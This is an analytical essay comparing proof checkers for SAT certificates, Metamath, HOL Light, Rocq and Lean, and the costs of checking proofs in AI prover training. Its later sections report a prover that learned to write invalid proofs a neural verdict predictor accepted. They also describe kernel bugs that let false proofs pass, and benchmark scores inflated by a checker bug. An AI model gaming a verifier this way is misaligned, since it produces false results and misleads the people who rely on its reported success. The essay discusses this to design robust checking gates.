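A checker can have bugs too, so several research groups have proved theirs correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two verified LRAT checkers, one in each of the theorem provers Coq and ACL2, and Heule used an ACL2 checker for Schur number five. The hexagon proof used cake_lpr, whose correctness proof extends down to the machine code. Another checker, lrat_isa, has a proof in Isabelle that extends almost as far.

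Szeider timed these checkers on two certificates from Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics. lrat_isa read the smaller one in a more compact binary form.

| Checker | Verified | CPU time, 276 MB certificate | CPU time, 58.7 GB certificate | Solving divided by checking, 58.7 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | yes | 0.7 s | — | — |
| lrat-check | no | 2.8 s | 10.5 min | 28 |
| cake_lpr | yes | 8.3 s | 43 min | 6.9 |
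| Lean, with Szeider's tool | yes, but not its compiler | 13.1 s | 52 min | 5.7 |

The last column assumes that the solver, which took 294 minutes, used one core throughout. The choice of checker changes the ratio by a factor of five. The verified checker lrat_isa was the fastest on the smaller certificate, so a verified checker doesn't have to be slow.

Checking has improved a great deal since 2017, when Schur number five took longer to check than to solve. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) credits the series of format changes that led to LRAT with making checking faster than solving with CaDiCaL. Szeider has reduced the memory required. In a 491-gigabyte certificate, at most 0.2% of the clauses were in use at any one time, and closing the gaps left by deleted clauses cut memory use from 23 gigabytes to 3.7 but increased CPU time by 45%. Certificates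 also compress well. Those he kept for a problem about queens on a chessboard shrank from 566 gigabytes to 96, and those for a Keller graph from 773 to 204.

A verified checker confirms that a formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula expresses the original problem. For Schur number five, a dozen lines of unverified C code produced the formula. Heule and Scheucher rewrote their hexagon formula to make it easier to solve. They could confirm one of the changes only for up to 12 points, although the theorem concerns 30 points. Heule and other colleagues later proved in Lean that the translation was correct.

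### SAT certificates in Lean

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic proves statements about binary numbers of a fixed width, such as the 32-bit integers that processors use. To prove that x + y = y + x for all 32-bit x and y, it works as follows:

1. It assumes that the statement is false for some x and y.
2. It replaces each number with 32 true-or-false variables and each addition with the logic of an adding circuit. The result is a formula that describes a counterexample.
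3. It runs CaDiCaL, which finds the formula unsatisfiable and writes an LRAT certificate.
4. A verified checker, written in Lean, checks the certificate.

Checking a `bv_decide` proof from source always runs the solver again, so it takes longer than the original solving did. An exported proof is quick to check, but it relies on an extra axiom for the calculation, as a `native_decide` proof does. A gate that allows only the standard axioms would therefore reject it.

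Mathlib's `lrat_proof` command avoids compiled code by turning each line of the certificate into steps for the kernel. It ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate, using a machine with 811 gigabytes of memory. lrat_isa checked the same certificate in 0.14 seconds. A strict gate would therefore be very hard to apply to SAT proofs of even moderate size.

Szeider's tool also relies on compiled code, and it handles much larger certificates than `bv_decide` was designed for. He used it to prove five theorems in Lean, including the correctness of the translation into a formula.

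| Theorem | Certificates | Solving (CPU-hours) | Checking in Lean (CPU-hours) | Solving divided by checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18 | 85.5 GB | 6.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Queens on a 19 × 19 board | 566 GB | 34.1 | 21.9 | 1.6 |
| One of the three Keller graphs | 773 GB | 50.6 | 199 | 0.25 |
| Van der Waerden number w(2;3,17) = 279 | 2.78 TB | 224 | 111 | 2.0 |
| Van der Waerden number w(2;3,18) = 312 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 | 3.7 |

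The Keller graph problem took four times as long to check as to solve. Confirming the clauses that rule out symmetrical cases took 180 of the 199 hours of checking. In the Ramsey example, more than half the checking time was overhead from building Lean files. Counting only the checker's own time, about 53 CPU-seconds per gigabyte, would raise the ratio of solving time to checking time from 2 to about 5.

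### Routine hardware and software

These are extreme problems in mathematics. Engineers also use SAT solvers every day to look for faults in chips and programs, and few of those runs take CPU-years. According to de Moura, `bv_decide` solves 96% of the bitvector problems in SMT-LIB, a standard benchmark collection, compared with 99% for Bitwuzla, the best unverified solver. He gives no timings, but the high success rate shows that the method works for far more than a few famous theorems.

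The objection is right about the total cost. At 53 CPU-seconds per gigabyte, a 10-megabyte certificate takes about half a second to check, which costs less than a thousandth of a cent. Storage and network speed don't matter at that size either.

It is less convincing about the ratio of solving to checking. A certificate grows with the solver's work in short and long runs alike, so there is little reason to expect a ratio in the thousands for small problems. A ratio between 1 and 30, as in most of Szeider's measurements, is a more reasonable guess.

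For an AI system, however, the solver may account for only a small part of the search cost. Suppose a model writes a one-line `bv_decide` proof for 1.1 cents, the earlier estimate for one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model. If the solver then runs for 3 seconds and the checker for half a second, a source check costs about 0.005 cents, excluding the time to start Lean. The full search costs more than 200 times as much as the check, and almost all of the difference is the cost of generating the model's text. The ratio approaches one only when the solver costs more than the model, which at these prices takes about 13 minutes of solving.

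It is hard to know in advance which problems will run that long. In the queens problem, the solver worked on 262,144 parts of a single formula. The median certificate was 38 kilobytes, and the largest was 16.8 gigabytes, more than 400,000 times as big.

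## Proof size and checking speed in other proof assistants

The hints in an LRAT certificate make it at least twice as long, but they let the checker skip a slow search. Proof assistants also differ in how much detail their proofs contain. Some formats include every step, so the checker only has to compare symbols, while others omit whatever the checker can compute for itself. Checking time therefore depends on the format as well as the theorem.

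The table lists the main systems in order of how much the checker works out for itself, starting with the least.

| System | What the checker works out | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath | The result of each substitution | A text file with every step |
| Metamath Zero | The same, plus the meaning of a definition where the proof calls for it | A binary file with every step |
| HOL Light, Isabelle | The result of each basic rule of logic | Usually the original script, which it runs again |
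| Dedukti | Whether two expressions match under a chosen set of equations | Proof terms |
| Rocq, Lean | The values of functions, including recursive ones | Proof terms |

### Metamath and its fast checkers

Norman Megill developed Metamath in 1990. A Metamath proof is a list of earlier results, each used with a particular substitution. Suppose the library has the axiom φ → (ψ → φ) and a rule that gives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. A proof of b → a from the assumption a then has three steps:

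1. a, which is the assumption.
2. a → (b → a), from the axiom, with a in place of φ and b in place of ψ.
3. b → a, from the rule, with a in place of φ and b → a in place of ψ.

The proof determines every substitution, so the checker only has to replace the letters with formulas, compare strings of symbols, and enforce restrictions on variables. For example, the axiom φ → ∀x φ means that if φ is true, it is true for every x, which holds only when φ doesn't mention x. With x = 0 in place of φ, it would imply that if x is 0, every number is 0.

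Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, describes substitution as essentially the whole algorithm for checking a Metamath proof. Computers can do it very quickly because it amounts to filling in a template. The algorithm is also easy to program, and over a dozen checkers are available, according to the FAQ on the Metamath website.

Metamath's largest library, set.mm, contained 47,069 theorems and 2,977 axioms and definitions, according to Eric Schmidt's count in a forum thread (van der Vekens 2026, *More than 50.000 theorems in set.mm*). Bartlett (2025, *metamath-docker and profiling checkmm.cpp*) timed six checkers doing the same job on the library. The fastest, metamath-knife, took 0.57 seconds, and the slowest, a Python program, took 14.9 seconds, about 26 times as long. The other four took between 3.1 and 6.0 seconds.

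The checker metamath-knife takes 0.57 seconds in total, or about 12 microseconds per theorem. Lean's official kernel takes up to 10 milliseconds per Mathlib theorem, about 800 times as long. Much of this gap comes from the checker rather than the format, since nano-lean reads the same Lean files and needs only 0.3 milliseconds per theorem. That is still about 26 times as long as metamath-knife takes, partly because the theorems and timing methods differ. The slow Python checker for Metamath takes about as long per theorem as the fastest checker for Lean.

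Metamath's files are small even though they record every proof step. In 2019, set.mm took up 34 MB for more than 34,000 theorems, or about 1 KB per theorem. Mathlib's export takes up nearly 30 KB per theorem, although Lean's kernel computes far more during checking. Mathlib's theorems are probably harder on average, and its terms contain many arguments that the elaborator inserted. A step in Metamath is little more than a reference to an earlier theorem, and people wrote most of the proofs by hand without powerful tactics.

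### Metamath Zero

Carneiro, who also wrote Lean4Lean, designed Metamath Zero to make checking even faster and to remove some weaknesses in Metamath. Its checker took 195 milliseconds to check a converted copy of set.mm on a 3.9 GHz Intel i7 processor. The fastest ordinary Metamath checker at the time, smm, took 927 milliseconds on the same type of processor. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes a newer checker for the Metamath Zero format that can run in a web browser, but still cites the 195-millisecond result as the record.

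Carneiro followed two principles, "avoid search" and "don't repeat yourself". The proof file is a list of simple instructions, such as "build an implication from these two expressions" or "apply this theorem". In the proof of b → a, the checker builds the expression b → a once and gives it a number, which every later step uses to refer to it.

As a result, the checker compares two long expressions by testing whether they are stored at the same place in memory, rather than symbol by symbol. This test takes the same short time however long the expressions are. If a careless sender builds an expression twice, the test fails and the checker rejects the proof. This can happen even to a valid proof, but it can't make the check slow.

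Carneiro concedes that the comparison with smm isn't fair, since he added information to set.mm and rearranged it to make it faster to check. But the format is designed for this kind of preparation, which a separate program does once and which nobody has to trust. For a library of about 1,000 theorems on arithmetic, the preparation took 306 milliseconds and the check took 2 milliseconds.

He also compares the 195 milliseconds with the "over an hour" that Isabelle, Coq and Lean needed to compile their standard libraries. This comparison is much less useful, as he acknowledges, because the libraries differ and compiling them includes running tactics. For Mathlib, the kernel accounted for only a small part of the compile time.

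### HOL Light and Isabelle

HOL Light and Isabelle use a design that Robin Milner introduced in Edinburgh LCF. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, dates that system to 1975–1985 in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). Milner's earlier Stanford LCF, from 1972, used a different design.

In this design, a theorem is a special type of data in a programming language. Only the kernel can create data of this type, and each of its functions carries out one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". A tactic can be any program, but it can produce a theorem only by calling these functions. The programming language enforces this restriction, so the kernel checks each step as the tactic takes it.

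The system therefore doesn't need to store the steps of a proof once the kernel has returned "q". Users rarely need those steps later, and the kernel can be very small. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, says HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines of code.

The disadvantage is that, without a stored proof, anyone else who wants to check the result has to run the original script again, including every search in its tactics. This is equivalent to a source check in Lean, and it can be slow. One large proof in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, shows that a compiler for the programming language CakeML is correct. Carneiro reports that it took about 14 hours to run.

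Users can also record the kernel's steps as it takes them. OpenTheory is a file format for such records, and Berghofer's *Proof terms in Isabelle* describes proof terms for that proof assistant. In the Kepler conjecture project, replaying recorded steps of the main argument was 7.5 times as fast as running the scripts.

### Rocq

Rocq (formerly Coq), like Lean, stores each proof as a term and lets the kernel compute, so its proof of 2 + 2 = 4 contains no record of the addition. In HOL Light, the kernel processes each use of an equation as a separate step.

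Letting the kernel compute makes proofs shorter but the kernel more complicated. The kernel has to accept definitions of recursive functions and check that each one terminates, because one that never does could lead to a contradiction. HOL Light builds recursive functions and data types such as lists from its basic rules, outside the kernel.

### Moving the same proofs between systems

Comparisons between libraries mix differences in format with differences in mathematics. Checking the same proofs in two systems is more informative. Blanqui and Gontard (2026) did this in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* by recording HOL Light's proofs and translating them into Rocq.

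Checking times are available for two of the libraries translated from HOL Light to Rocq. The base library covers elementary logic and arithmetic, and its proofs take up 1 GB in Rocq. The second, Multivariate, has more than 20,000 theorems, mostly in analysis and topology. HOL Light recorded 135 GB of proofs for it, which became 91 GB of Rocq files, or about 4.5 MB per theorem. Mathlib's export is 150 times smaller per theorem.

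The files are so large because HOL Light's steps are tiny. Renaming a variable inside a formula counts as a step, and so does putting an argument into a function. HOL Light therefore needs a long proof to show that two expressions are equal after many such changes. Rocq would accept them as the same expression without any recorded steps, but it still has to check the steps in the translated proof.

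| Library | HOL Light | Rocq | Rocq's time divided by HOL Light's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 min 10 s | 10 min | 8.6 |
| Multivariate | 2 h 30 min, including recording | 21 h | 8.4 |
| Multivariate divided by base | 129 | 126 | |

Moving the proofs to Rocq multiplies the checking time by about 8.5 for both libraries. In both systems, Multivariate takes about 130 times as long to check as the base library. Checking time is therefore roughly the product of two factors, one for the mathematics and one for the system. This pattern is based on only four measurements, and it depends on the translation being mechanical. A proof written for Rocq could use its ability to compute and might be much shorter.

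The factor for the system can also change. In earlier work, Rocq took 30 minutes to check the base library and couldn't finish checking Multivariate. Blanqui and Gontard split large proofs into several files, shared repeated type expressions, and used more processor cores. They also made each proof depend only on the statements of earlier theorems, much as Prove2Me did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking the base library then took a third as long, with the same checker and theorems.

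Surprisingly, HOL Light ran all the tactics from the scripts and still finished long before Rocq had checked the recorded results. In the Kepler project, by contrast, replaying the recorded steps was faster. Replaying a record saves time only if reading and checking it takes less work than the search that produced it, and 91 GB of small steps takes a lot of work to read and check.

Experiments with Dedukti show smaller effects. Dedukti is a general-purpose checker in which users declare the rules of a logic and then check proofs that use them. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) reports that, after compression, the translated files were 3 to 4 times as large as the OpenTheory originals. OpenTheory checked the standard library in around 5 seconds, and translating it and checking the result in Dedukti took about four times as long.

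The kernel that produces a proof also affects its size and checking time. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) compares HOL Light with HOLALA, a version with an extended kernel. With HOLALA, the Dedukti files were 35% smaller and took 38% less time to check. A larger kernel can therefore make proofs shorter and faster to check, but people have to trust more code. *ProofCloud* (2024) reports a similar but weaker effect from a newer version of OpenTheory, with files about 7% smaller and checks about 5% faster.

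Some translations could in theory grow much more. A Metamath theorem about several variables can cover cases where some of them are the same, while Metamath Zero needs a separate theorem for each case. Two variables give two cases, but ten give 115,975. Carneiro found that this isn't a problem in practice, because nearly all theorems in set.mm require the variables to be different.

### Which timings are comparable

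| Proofs | Checker | Size | Time | Hardware | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| set.mm | smm | 34 MB | 0.93 s | Intel i7, 3.9 GHz | 2019 |
| set.mm, converted | Metamath Zero | — | 0.195 s | Intel i7, 3.9 GHz | 2019 |
| set.mm | metamath-knife | — | 0.57 s | Docker container | 2025 |
| set.mm | Python checker | — | 14.9 s | Docker container | 2025 |
| HOL Light base library | HOL Light | — | 1 min 10 s | — | 2026 |
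| HOL Light base library, translated | Rocq | 1 GB | 10 min | — | 2026 |
| Multivariate | HOL Light | 135 GB recorded | 2 h 30 min | Intel i9, 32 threads, 128 GB memory | 2026 |
| Multivariate, translated | Rocq | 91 GB | 21 h | Intel i9, 32 threads, 128 GB memory | 2026 |
| OpenTheory standard library | Dedukti | 16.1 MB compressed | 30.8 s | — | 2024 |
| The same, with HOLALA | Dedukti | 10.4 MB compressed | 19.1 s | — | 2024 |
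| Mathlib | Lean's official kernel | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | Instruction count | 2026 |
| Mathlib | nano-lean | 5.9 GB | 63 s | Instruction count | 2026 |

The two rows in each of the six pairs can reasonably be compared. The HOL Light and Rocq pairs need some caution, because elapsed time on a 32-thread machine doesn't show how much work each system did. If Rocq used many threads and HOL Light only one, the difference in CPU time would be larger than 8.5.

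Comparing rows from different pairs reveals little about format, because set.mm and Mathlib contain different theorems and the Lean times are calculated from instruction counts. Still, changing only the checker made a larger difference (a factor of 26 for Metamath and 32 for Lean) than changing the format (a factor of between 1.6 and about 9). Anyone running a gate with a slow check should therefore probably look for a better checker before changing the format.

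### Paulson's case against proof terms

In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean and Rocq have no good reason to keep proof terms. Both systems treat all proofs of a proposition as equal, so nothing later can depend on which proof was used. Milner showed decades ago that a system can check each step as it is made, without storing the proof. Paulson thinks it is "nuts" to use tens of megabytes on "giant terms that denote nothing" when memory is expensive. He would rather have a proof text that people can read.

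In another Hacker News discussion, the commenter nrds replied that Paulson had misunderstood Lean. Once the kernel has checked a theorem, later proofs use only its statement, and the kernel no longer needs the proof term. The commenter wasn't sure whether Lean removes the term from memory, but argued that keeping it would only be for the user's convenience. A second commenter thought Milner's method saves a constant factor, which mattered more in the 1980s than it does today.

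The reply is right about what the kernel needs after a check, but it doesn't cover what happens during one. Lean has to build the whole term for a theorem before the kernel can start checking it, whereas HOL Light can discard each intermediate result as soon as the next step has used it, even in the middle of a proof. This difference hardly matters for an ordinary theorem, but it could matter a great deal for a machine-generated proof with hundreds of millions of steps. It may be part of why Mathlib's `lrat_proof` command ran out of memory on a machine with 811 GB.

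Paulson's argument also assumes that the person who runs the proof and the person who relies on it can use the same script. For a gate that receives proofs from strangers, the stored term is the useful part, because the gate can check it without running the sender's tactics. If storage is a problem, the gate can delete the term after checking it.

### A format for hostile or very long proofs

HOL Light's usual way of working is poorly suited to hostile proofs because the sender's script is a program that runs alongside the kernel, and the check relies on the programming language to keep the two apart. Carneiro notes that John Harrison, HOL Light's author, had pointed out a way around this protection that exploited programs' ability to change stored text. Recording the proof steps and sending them to a separate checker avoids this risk, though the record may be enormous.

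Lean's exported terms also allow the gate to run a separate checker, but a kernel that does more has more places for bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false. Lean and the independent checker nanoda both accepted it. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, explains that the proof was wrong and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

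The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) trace the bug to incomplete handling of certain nested data types. A nested type uses itself inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. A malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, even with Comparator. nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers fixed the bug on 28 July. HOL Light builds its data types outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code couldn't produce a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

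Plain Metamath treats a definition as just another axiom, and in 2019 only one of its 17 known checkers could test whether a definition was harmless. A hostile sender could therefore disguise a false assumption as a definition. The readme for Metamath Zero mentions several soundness issues of this kind. A gate could ban new definitions, but long proofs need them.

Metamath Zero comes closest to what a gate needs. Carneiro designed it for checking proofs that strangers send in for a published statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Some of these proofs may be sent in bad faith, and some may be "gigabytes-long machine learned proofs". The statement and its axioms go in a short file that people can read. The sender's file can add definitions and lemmas but no axioms. The checker is a separate program, so none of the sender's code runs in its process.

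Its resource use is also predictable. Checking set.mm took less than 1 MB of memory, even though the library includes deliberate stress tests. Checking time is at most proportional to the length of the proof multiplied by the length of the longest theorem statement. To make a check very slow, a sender has to write a statement nearly as long as the whole file and then use it many times. A gate can prevent this by limiting the length of each statement. A length limit would not work for Lean, because a one-word proof can require a computation of any size.

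The main drawback is that computation has to be written out. This is manageable for the certificate of a 60-digit prime. Multiplying two 60-digit numbers by hand takes 3,600 products of single digits, so a few thousand multiplications come to roughly ten million steps. The four-colour theorem is much harder. Its 137 largest configurations together have about 2.7 billion cases, and at 100 bytes per case the file would be about 270 GB.

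AI provers also write their proofs in Lean, so a gate based on Metamath Zero would need a translator. The checker would catch any mistake in translating a proof, but the translation of the statement would have to be trusted. When Carneiro moved Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers from set.mm into Lean, he had to prove that the two systems' whole numbers correspond and then restate the theorem in Lean's usual style. Someone would have to do similar work for every new concept in a statement. This is easy for the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem but much harder for statements about the Navier–Stokes equations.

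For the proofs AI systems now produce, exported Lean terms are therefore more practical. Checking them requires strict limits on computation and at least two independent checkers, though even two can fail on the same proof, as happened with Kumar's. Metamath Zero is better when the statement is easy to express in its language and the proof involves little calculation, especially if the file is very large and comes from a stranger.

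## When the checker limits training and search

A prover can call Lean thousands of times before it finds a proof, which the recipient may check only once. Suppose a system makes 8,192 attempts at one problem, each check takes 10 CPU-seconds, and one attempt succeeds. Checking all the attempts takes about 23 CPU-hours, while rechecking the accepted proof takes 10 CPU-seconds. At 5 cents per CPU-hour, checking the attempts costs $1.14 and rechecking the accepted proof costs about a hundredth of a cent.

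Those 23 CPU-hours count toward the search cost, so the ratio of search cost to checking cost would be 8,192 even if generating the attempts took no compute. A checker ten times slower wouldn't change this part of the ratio, because checking the attempts and checking the final proof would both take ten times as long.

### Why training needs so many verdicts

In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. At each step, the model writes eight proofs for each of 128 problems, and training makes it more likely to write proofs like the ones that did better than the rest of their group. Each step therefore needs 1,024 verdicts, and the run of about 170 steps needed about 174,000. The proofs are used only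 to train the model, so even the valid ones never reach a gate.

A prover that searches tactic by tactic calls Lean even more often. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list for AlphaProof's main training stage, the first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations, each of which explores the search tree once. The limit rises by 17% after each failure until it reaches the maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures. The network proposes six tactics at a time. If every simulation tests six new tactics, Lean runs 1,500 tactics in the first attempt and 96,000 in an attempt with 16,000 simulations.

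The share of attempts that fail depends on the problems. Of the proofs Milikic and colleagues collected from three public provers, 62% were valid on miniF2F but only 9% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. In their own training run, 64% of the proofs with a verdict were valid. This high share is probably deliberate, since GRPO provides no training signal from a problem if all eight attempts fail.

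### Keeping Lean loaded

Keeping Mathlib loaded between attempts saved one prover about 10 seconds per check, according to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025).

The basic tool for this is the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that keeps Lean running and accepts one command after another. It can process a whole proof or a single tactic, but each copy uses only one processor core. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that runs a pool of REPLs, one per core. The server separates each submission's import lines from the rest, looks for an idle REPL that has already loaded the same imports, and sends it only the rest. When the pool is full, the server replaces the REPL that has gone unused for longest.

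The table compares servers by core time per proof, which is the number of cores divided by the number of proofs checked per second. NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean Workbook are collections of competition-style problems. The figures for AXLE, a cloud service from the company Axiom Math, come from *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026).

| Server | Proofs | Cores | Proofs per second | Core-seconds per proof |
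|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina Lean Server | 9,419 from NuminaMath-LEAN | 64 | 19.8 | 3.2 |
| Kimina Lean Server, without reuse | 9,419 from NuminaMath-LEAN | 64 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| LeanInteract | 9,419 from NuminaMath-LEAN | 64 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| leanclient | 9,419 from NuminaMath-LEAN | 64 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 5,000 for Lean Workbook | 8 | 2.13 | 3.8 |
| AXLE | 5,000 for Lean Workbook | 8 | 2.09 | 3.8 |
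| A new Lean process each time | 5,000 for Lean Workbook | 8 | 1.03 | 7.8 |
| Milikic and colleagues' pool | 78,074 requests, from three AI provers | 64 | 0.835 | 77 |

Reusing a loaded Mathlib roughly halves the work in both sets of tests, but the type of proof matters far more. The pool in the last row also reuses Mathlib, and it needed only about 11 core-seconds per proof in a separate test on NuminaMath-LEAN, compared with 77 in the table. The processors and time limits differed, but most of this sevenfold gap probably comes from differences between the proofs. At 77 core-seconds each, checking the 8,192 attempts in the opening example would take about 175 CPU-hours instead of 23.

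AXLE starts a separate sandboxed process for every request, so a bad attempt can't affect later ones. This raises the median time from 0.75 to 1.05 seconds but barely reduces the number of proofs checked per second. Isolation is worth the added time in training, where a model can learn to exploit any fault in the checker. Ren and Li (2026) note in *Isabelle Pool Server* that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 traced inflated benchmark results to a bug that stopped Lean from reporting `sorry`.

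### Going back to an earlier step

Tree search must be able to return to an earlier point in a proof and try something else. *Pantograph* (2024) describes a tool for this purpose, written in Lean, that runs individual tactics through Lean's own tactic evaluator. The tool can also work on each remaining goal separately. LeanDojo, an older tool, provides an environment for proof search and for extracting training data. Dos Santos and colleagues consider neither tool suited to checking the large numbers of proofs that reinforcement learning needs. They point out that Pantograph, like the REPL, uses a single thread.

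Ren and Li used a server for Isabelle to measure how much time is saved by restoring a saved state instead of replaying the file. They picked 200 points in the proofs of a large library, tried the next step at each, and went back. Restoring a saved state took a median of 4 milliseconds. Replaying the file from its beginning took 8 seconds for points near the start and 91 seconds for points near the end. For a search that tries 100 alternatives near the end of a file, replaying would therefore take about two and a half hours in total, while restoring at the median speed would take less than a second.

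With 32 workers already running, the server checked 53 blocks of proof per second, 24 times as many as with one worker. When every theory needed a newly started worker, the rate fell to 15 per second, because starting 32 workers at once increased the start-up time from 6 seconds to 156.

For Lean, *LeanFlow* (2026) describes a similar shortcut called LeanProbe. It processes a file up to the theorem an agent is working on, saves the result, and then checks each new version of that theorem from there.

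A server can also reject some attempts without running Lean. Milikic and colleagues reject any program that has no theorem, imports the wrong files, contains a forbidden word such as `sorry`, or is longer than 262,144 characters. Attempts that pass these tests still have a time limit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, for example, sets the limit at 15 seconds and counts anything slower as a failure.

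### How many processor cores an accelerator needs

If a model takes g accelerator-seconds to write an attempt and Lean takes c core-seconds to check it, Lean needs c/g cores per accelerator to keep up. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000 tokens per attempt takes about 0.28 accelerator-seconds, by the method used earlier for a 32-billion-parameter model. If each check takes 10 core-seconds, Lean needs about 36 cores per accelerator. The 32-billion-parameter model takes 13 accelerator-seconds to write its 20,000 tokens, so Lean needs less than one core per accelerator. Models that reason at length before writing a proof therefore need far fewer cores per accelerator for checking.

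Published hardware figures are incomplete. According to Milikic and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used thousands of CPU cores to run Lean during its tree search, and Kimina-Prover Preview used 640 for reinforcement learning. They don't give the number of accelerators for either system, so the ratio of CPU cores to accelerators can't be calculated from their figures. AlphaProof's published budgets count only TPU time.

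Their own setup had 64 Lean workers and eight H100 GPUs, or eight workers per GPU. A training step took about 1,050 seconds. Writing the proofs and updating the model took 630 seconds, and Lean took the other 420, or 40%.

Eight workers per GPU should have been enough. Writing and training took about 4.9 GPU-seconds per proof, and checking took at most 26 core-seconds, so the formula calls for about five cores per GPU. The GPUs still sat idle during checking, because Lean checked the proofs after the model had written them all and the update needed every verdict. More cores wouldn't have helped much. In a separate test, going from 32 workers to 64 raised throughput by 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%. Milikic and colleagues think the slowest proofs determined how long each batch took, since an extra core can't speed up a check that runs on one core.

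The wait costs much more than the checking. At 5 cents per core-hour, 64 cores cost 37 cents for 420 seconds, while eight GPUs waiting for the same period cost $2.80 at $3 per hour each. Together they make up 43% of the step's $7.37 cost. The average check costs less than a twentieth of a cent, so judging the cost of checking by that price would miss nearly all of this expense.

Checking can also take most of the time when candidates are very quick to produce. *Lean-PEP* (2026) describes a system that proves bounds on the performance of algorithms. In seven tests on a laptop processor, the system constructed each candidate in less than 2 seconds, and Lean took between 46 and 68 seconds to verify it, at least 23 times as long. Here even the final check takes longer than finding the proof, which can happen when a proof requires the checker to run computations. That check still costs less than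 a tenth of a cent if it runs on one core.

### Predicting Lean's verdict

Milikic and colleagues tried to shorten the wait by training language models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. They used 4.84 million programs for which they already had Lean's verdict. Their best practical method has two stages:

1. An 8-billion-parameter model reads the proof and outputs a single token, "true" or "false". Proofs that it considers more likely to be invalid go no further.
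2. A 4-billion-parameter model copies the remaining proofs and inserts the goals and error messages that it expects from Lean. A proof passes if the model reaches the end without predicting an error.

The method's prediction matched Lean's result on 87.8% of the 68,932 proofs from the three public provers. One GPU handled 3.48 proofs per second, about four times as many as the 64-worker Lean pool. At the prices used here, a prediction costs about 0.024 cents and a Lean check about 0.11 cents.

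Suppose a search produces 1,000 attempts, of which 10 are valid. Checking them all in Lean costs about $1.06. The two-stage method passes about 97% of valid proofs and about 19% of invalid ones (the second figure is calculated from its accuracy). If those rates hold here, Lean has roughly 196 attempts left to check, and the predictions and checks cost about 45 cents in total. The method has a small chance of rejecting each valid proof, but the search can't accept an invalid one because Lean still checks every attempt that passes.

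Predictions can also determine which attempts Lean checks first. For ProofNet problems with at least one valid attempt, checking only the most promising attempt found a valid proof 57% of the time, compared with 48% for an attempt chosen at random. With eight checks per problem, the advantage almost disappeared (90% compared with 88%).

In training, Milikic and colleagues started Lean and the two-stage method on each batch at the same time. The predictions were ready after about 90 seconds, when Lean had finished 43% of its verdicts. The system kept those verdicts and used predictions for the rest. The table gives the resulting scores on miniF2F, where Lean checked every proof.

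| Source of verdicts in training | Seconds per step | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | — | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Lean and two-stage predictions | 720 | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Two-stage predictions only | — | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and a much smaller predictor | — | 48.4% | 63.1% |

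Combining Lean's verdicts with predicted ones cut the time per training step by 31%, with almost no loss in pass@1. Giving Lean less time to check each proof saved as much time but produced a worse prover, perhaps partly because correct proofs that took too long to check earned no reward.

Training the predictors took 740 GPU-hours, excluding data collection, and they saved about 130 GPU-hours in a training run. They would have to be used in about six such runs to save as much GPU time as their own training took. Milikic and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory with many more CPU cores might gain less from them.

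### Why a prediction can't replace the final check

An accuracy of 87.8% is far too low for deciding which proofs to accept. If 9% of submissions were valid, as on ProofNet, and the predictor kept the same error rates, about two-thirds of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

The predictor also becomes less accurate when a model trains against it. At step 25, the two-stage method accepted 18% of invalid proofs. By step 250 it accepted 29%, even though more than two-fifths of the verdicts still came from Lean. The smallest predictor, which has 395 million parameters and can judge 264 proofs per second, eventually accepted 99.6% of invalid proofs. The prover had apparently learned to write invalid proofs that this predictor accepted. After one pass through the training problems, the prover was already worse at writing valid proofs than before training.

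Anyone who could submit many attempts would put the same pressure on a gate, and a more accurate predictor would only make its mistakes take longer to find. Accepting a prediction would also mean trusting a neural network, which a formal proof is meant to make unnecessary.

Developers of faster checking tools also generally keep a separate final check. In *LeanFlow*, LeanProbe only gives feedback, and the finished file must pass standard Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) allows unfinished parts during the search but requires a fresh check of the completed proof. Ren and Li recommend a complete rebuild when a verdict must be final. Their faster checks agreed with a rebuild in all 890 comparisons, so the rebuild is a precaution against faults that those tests didn't reveal.

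### The price of a strict final check

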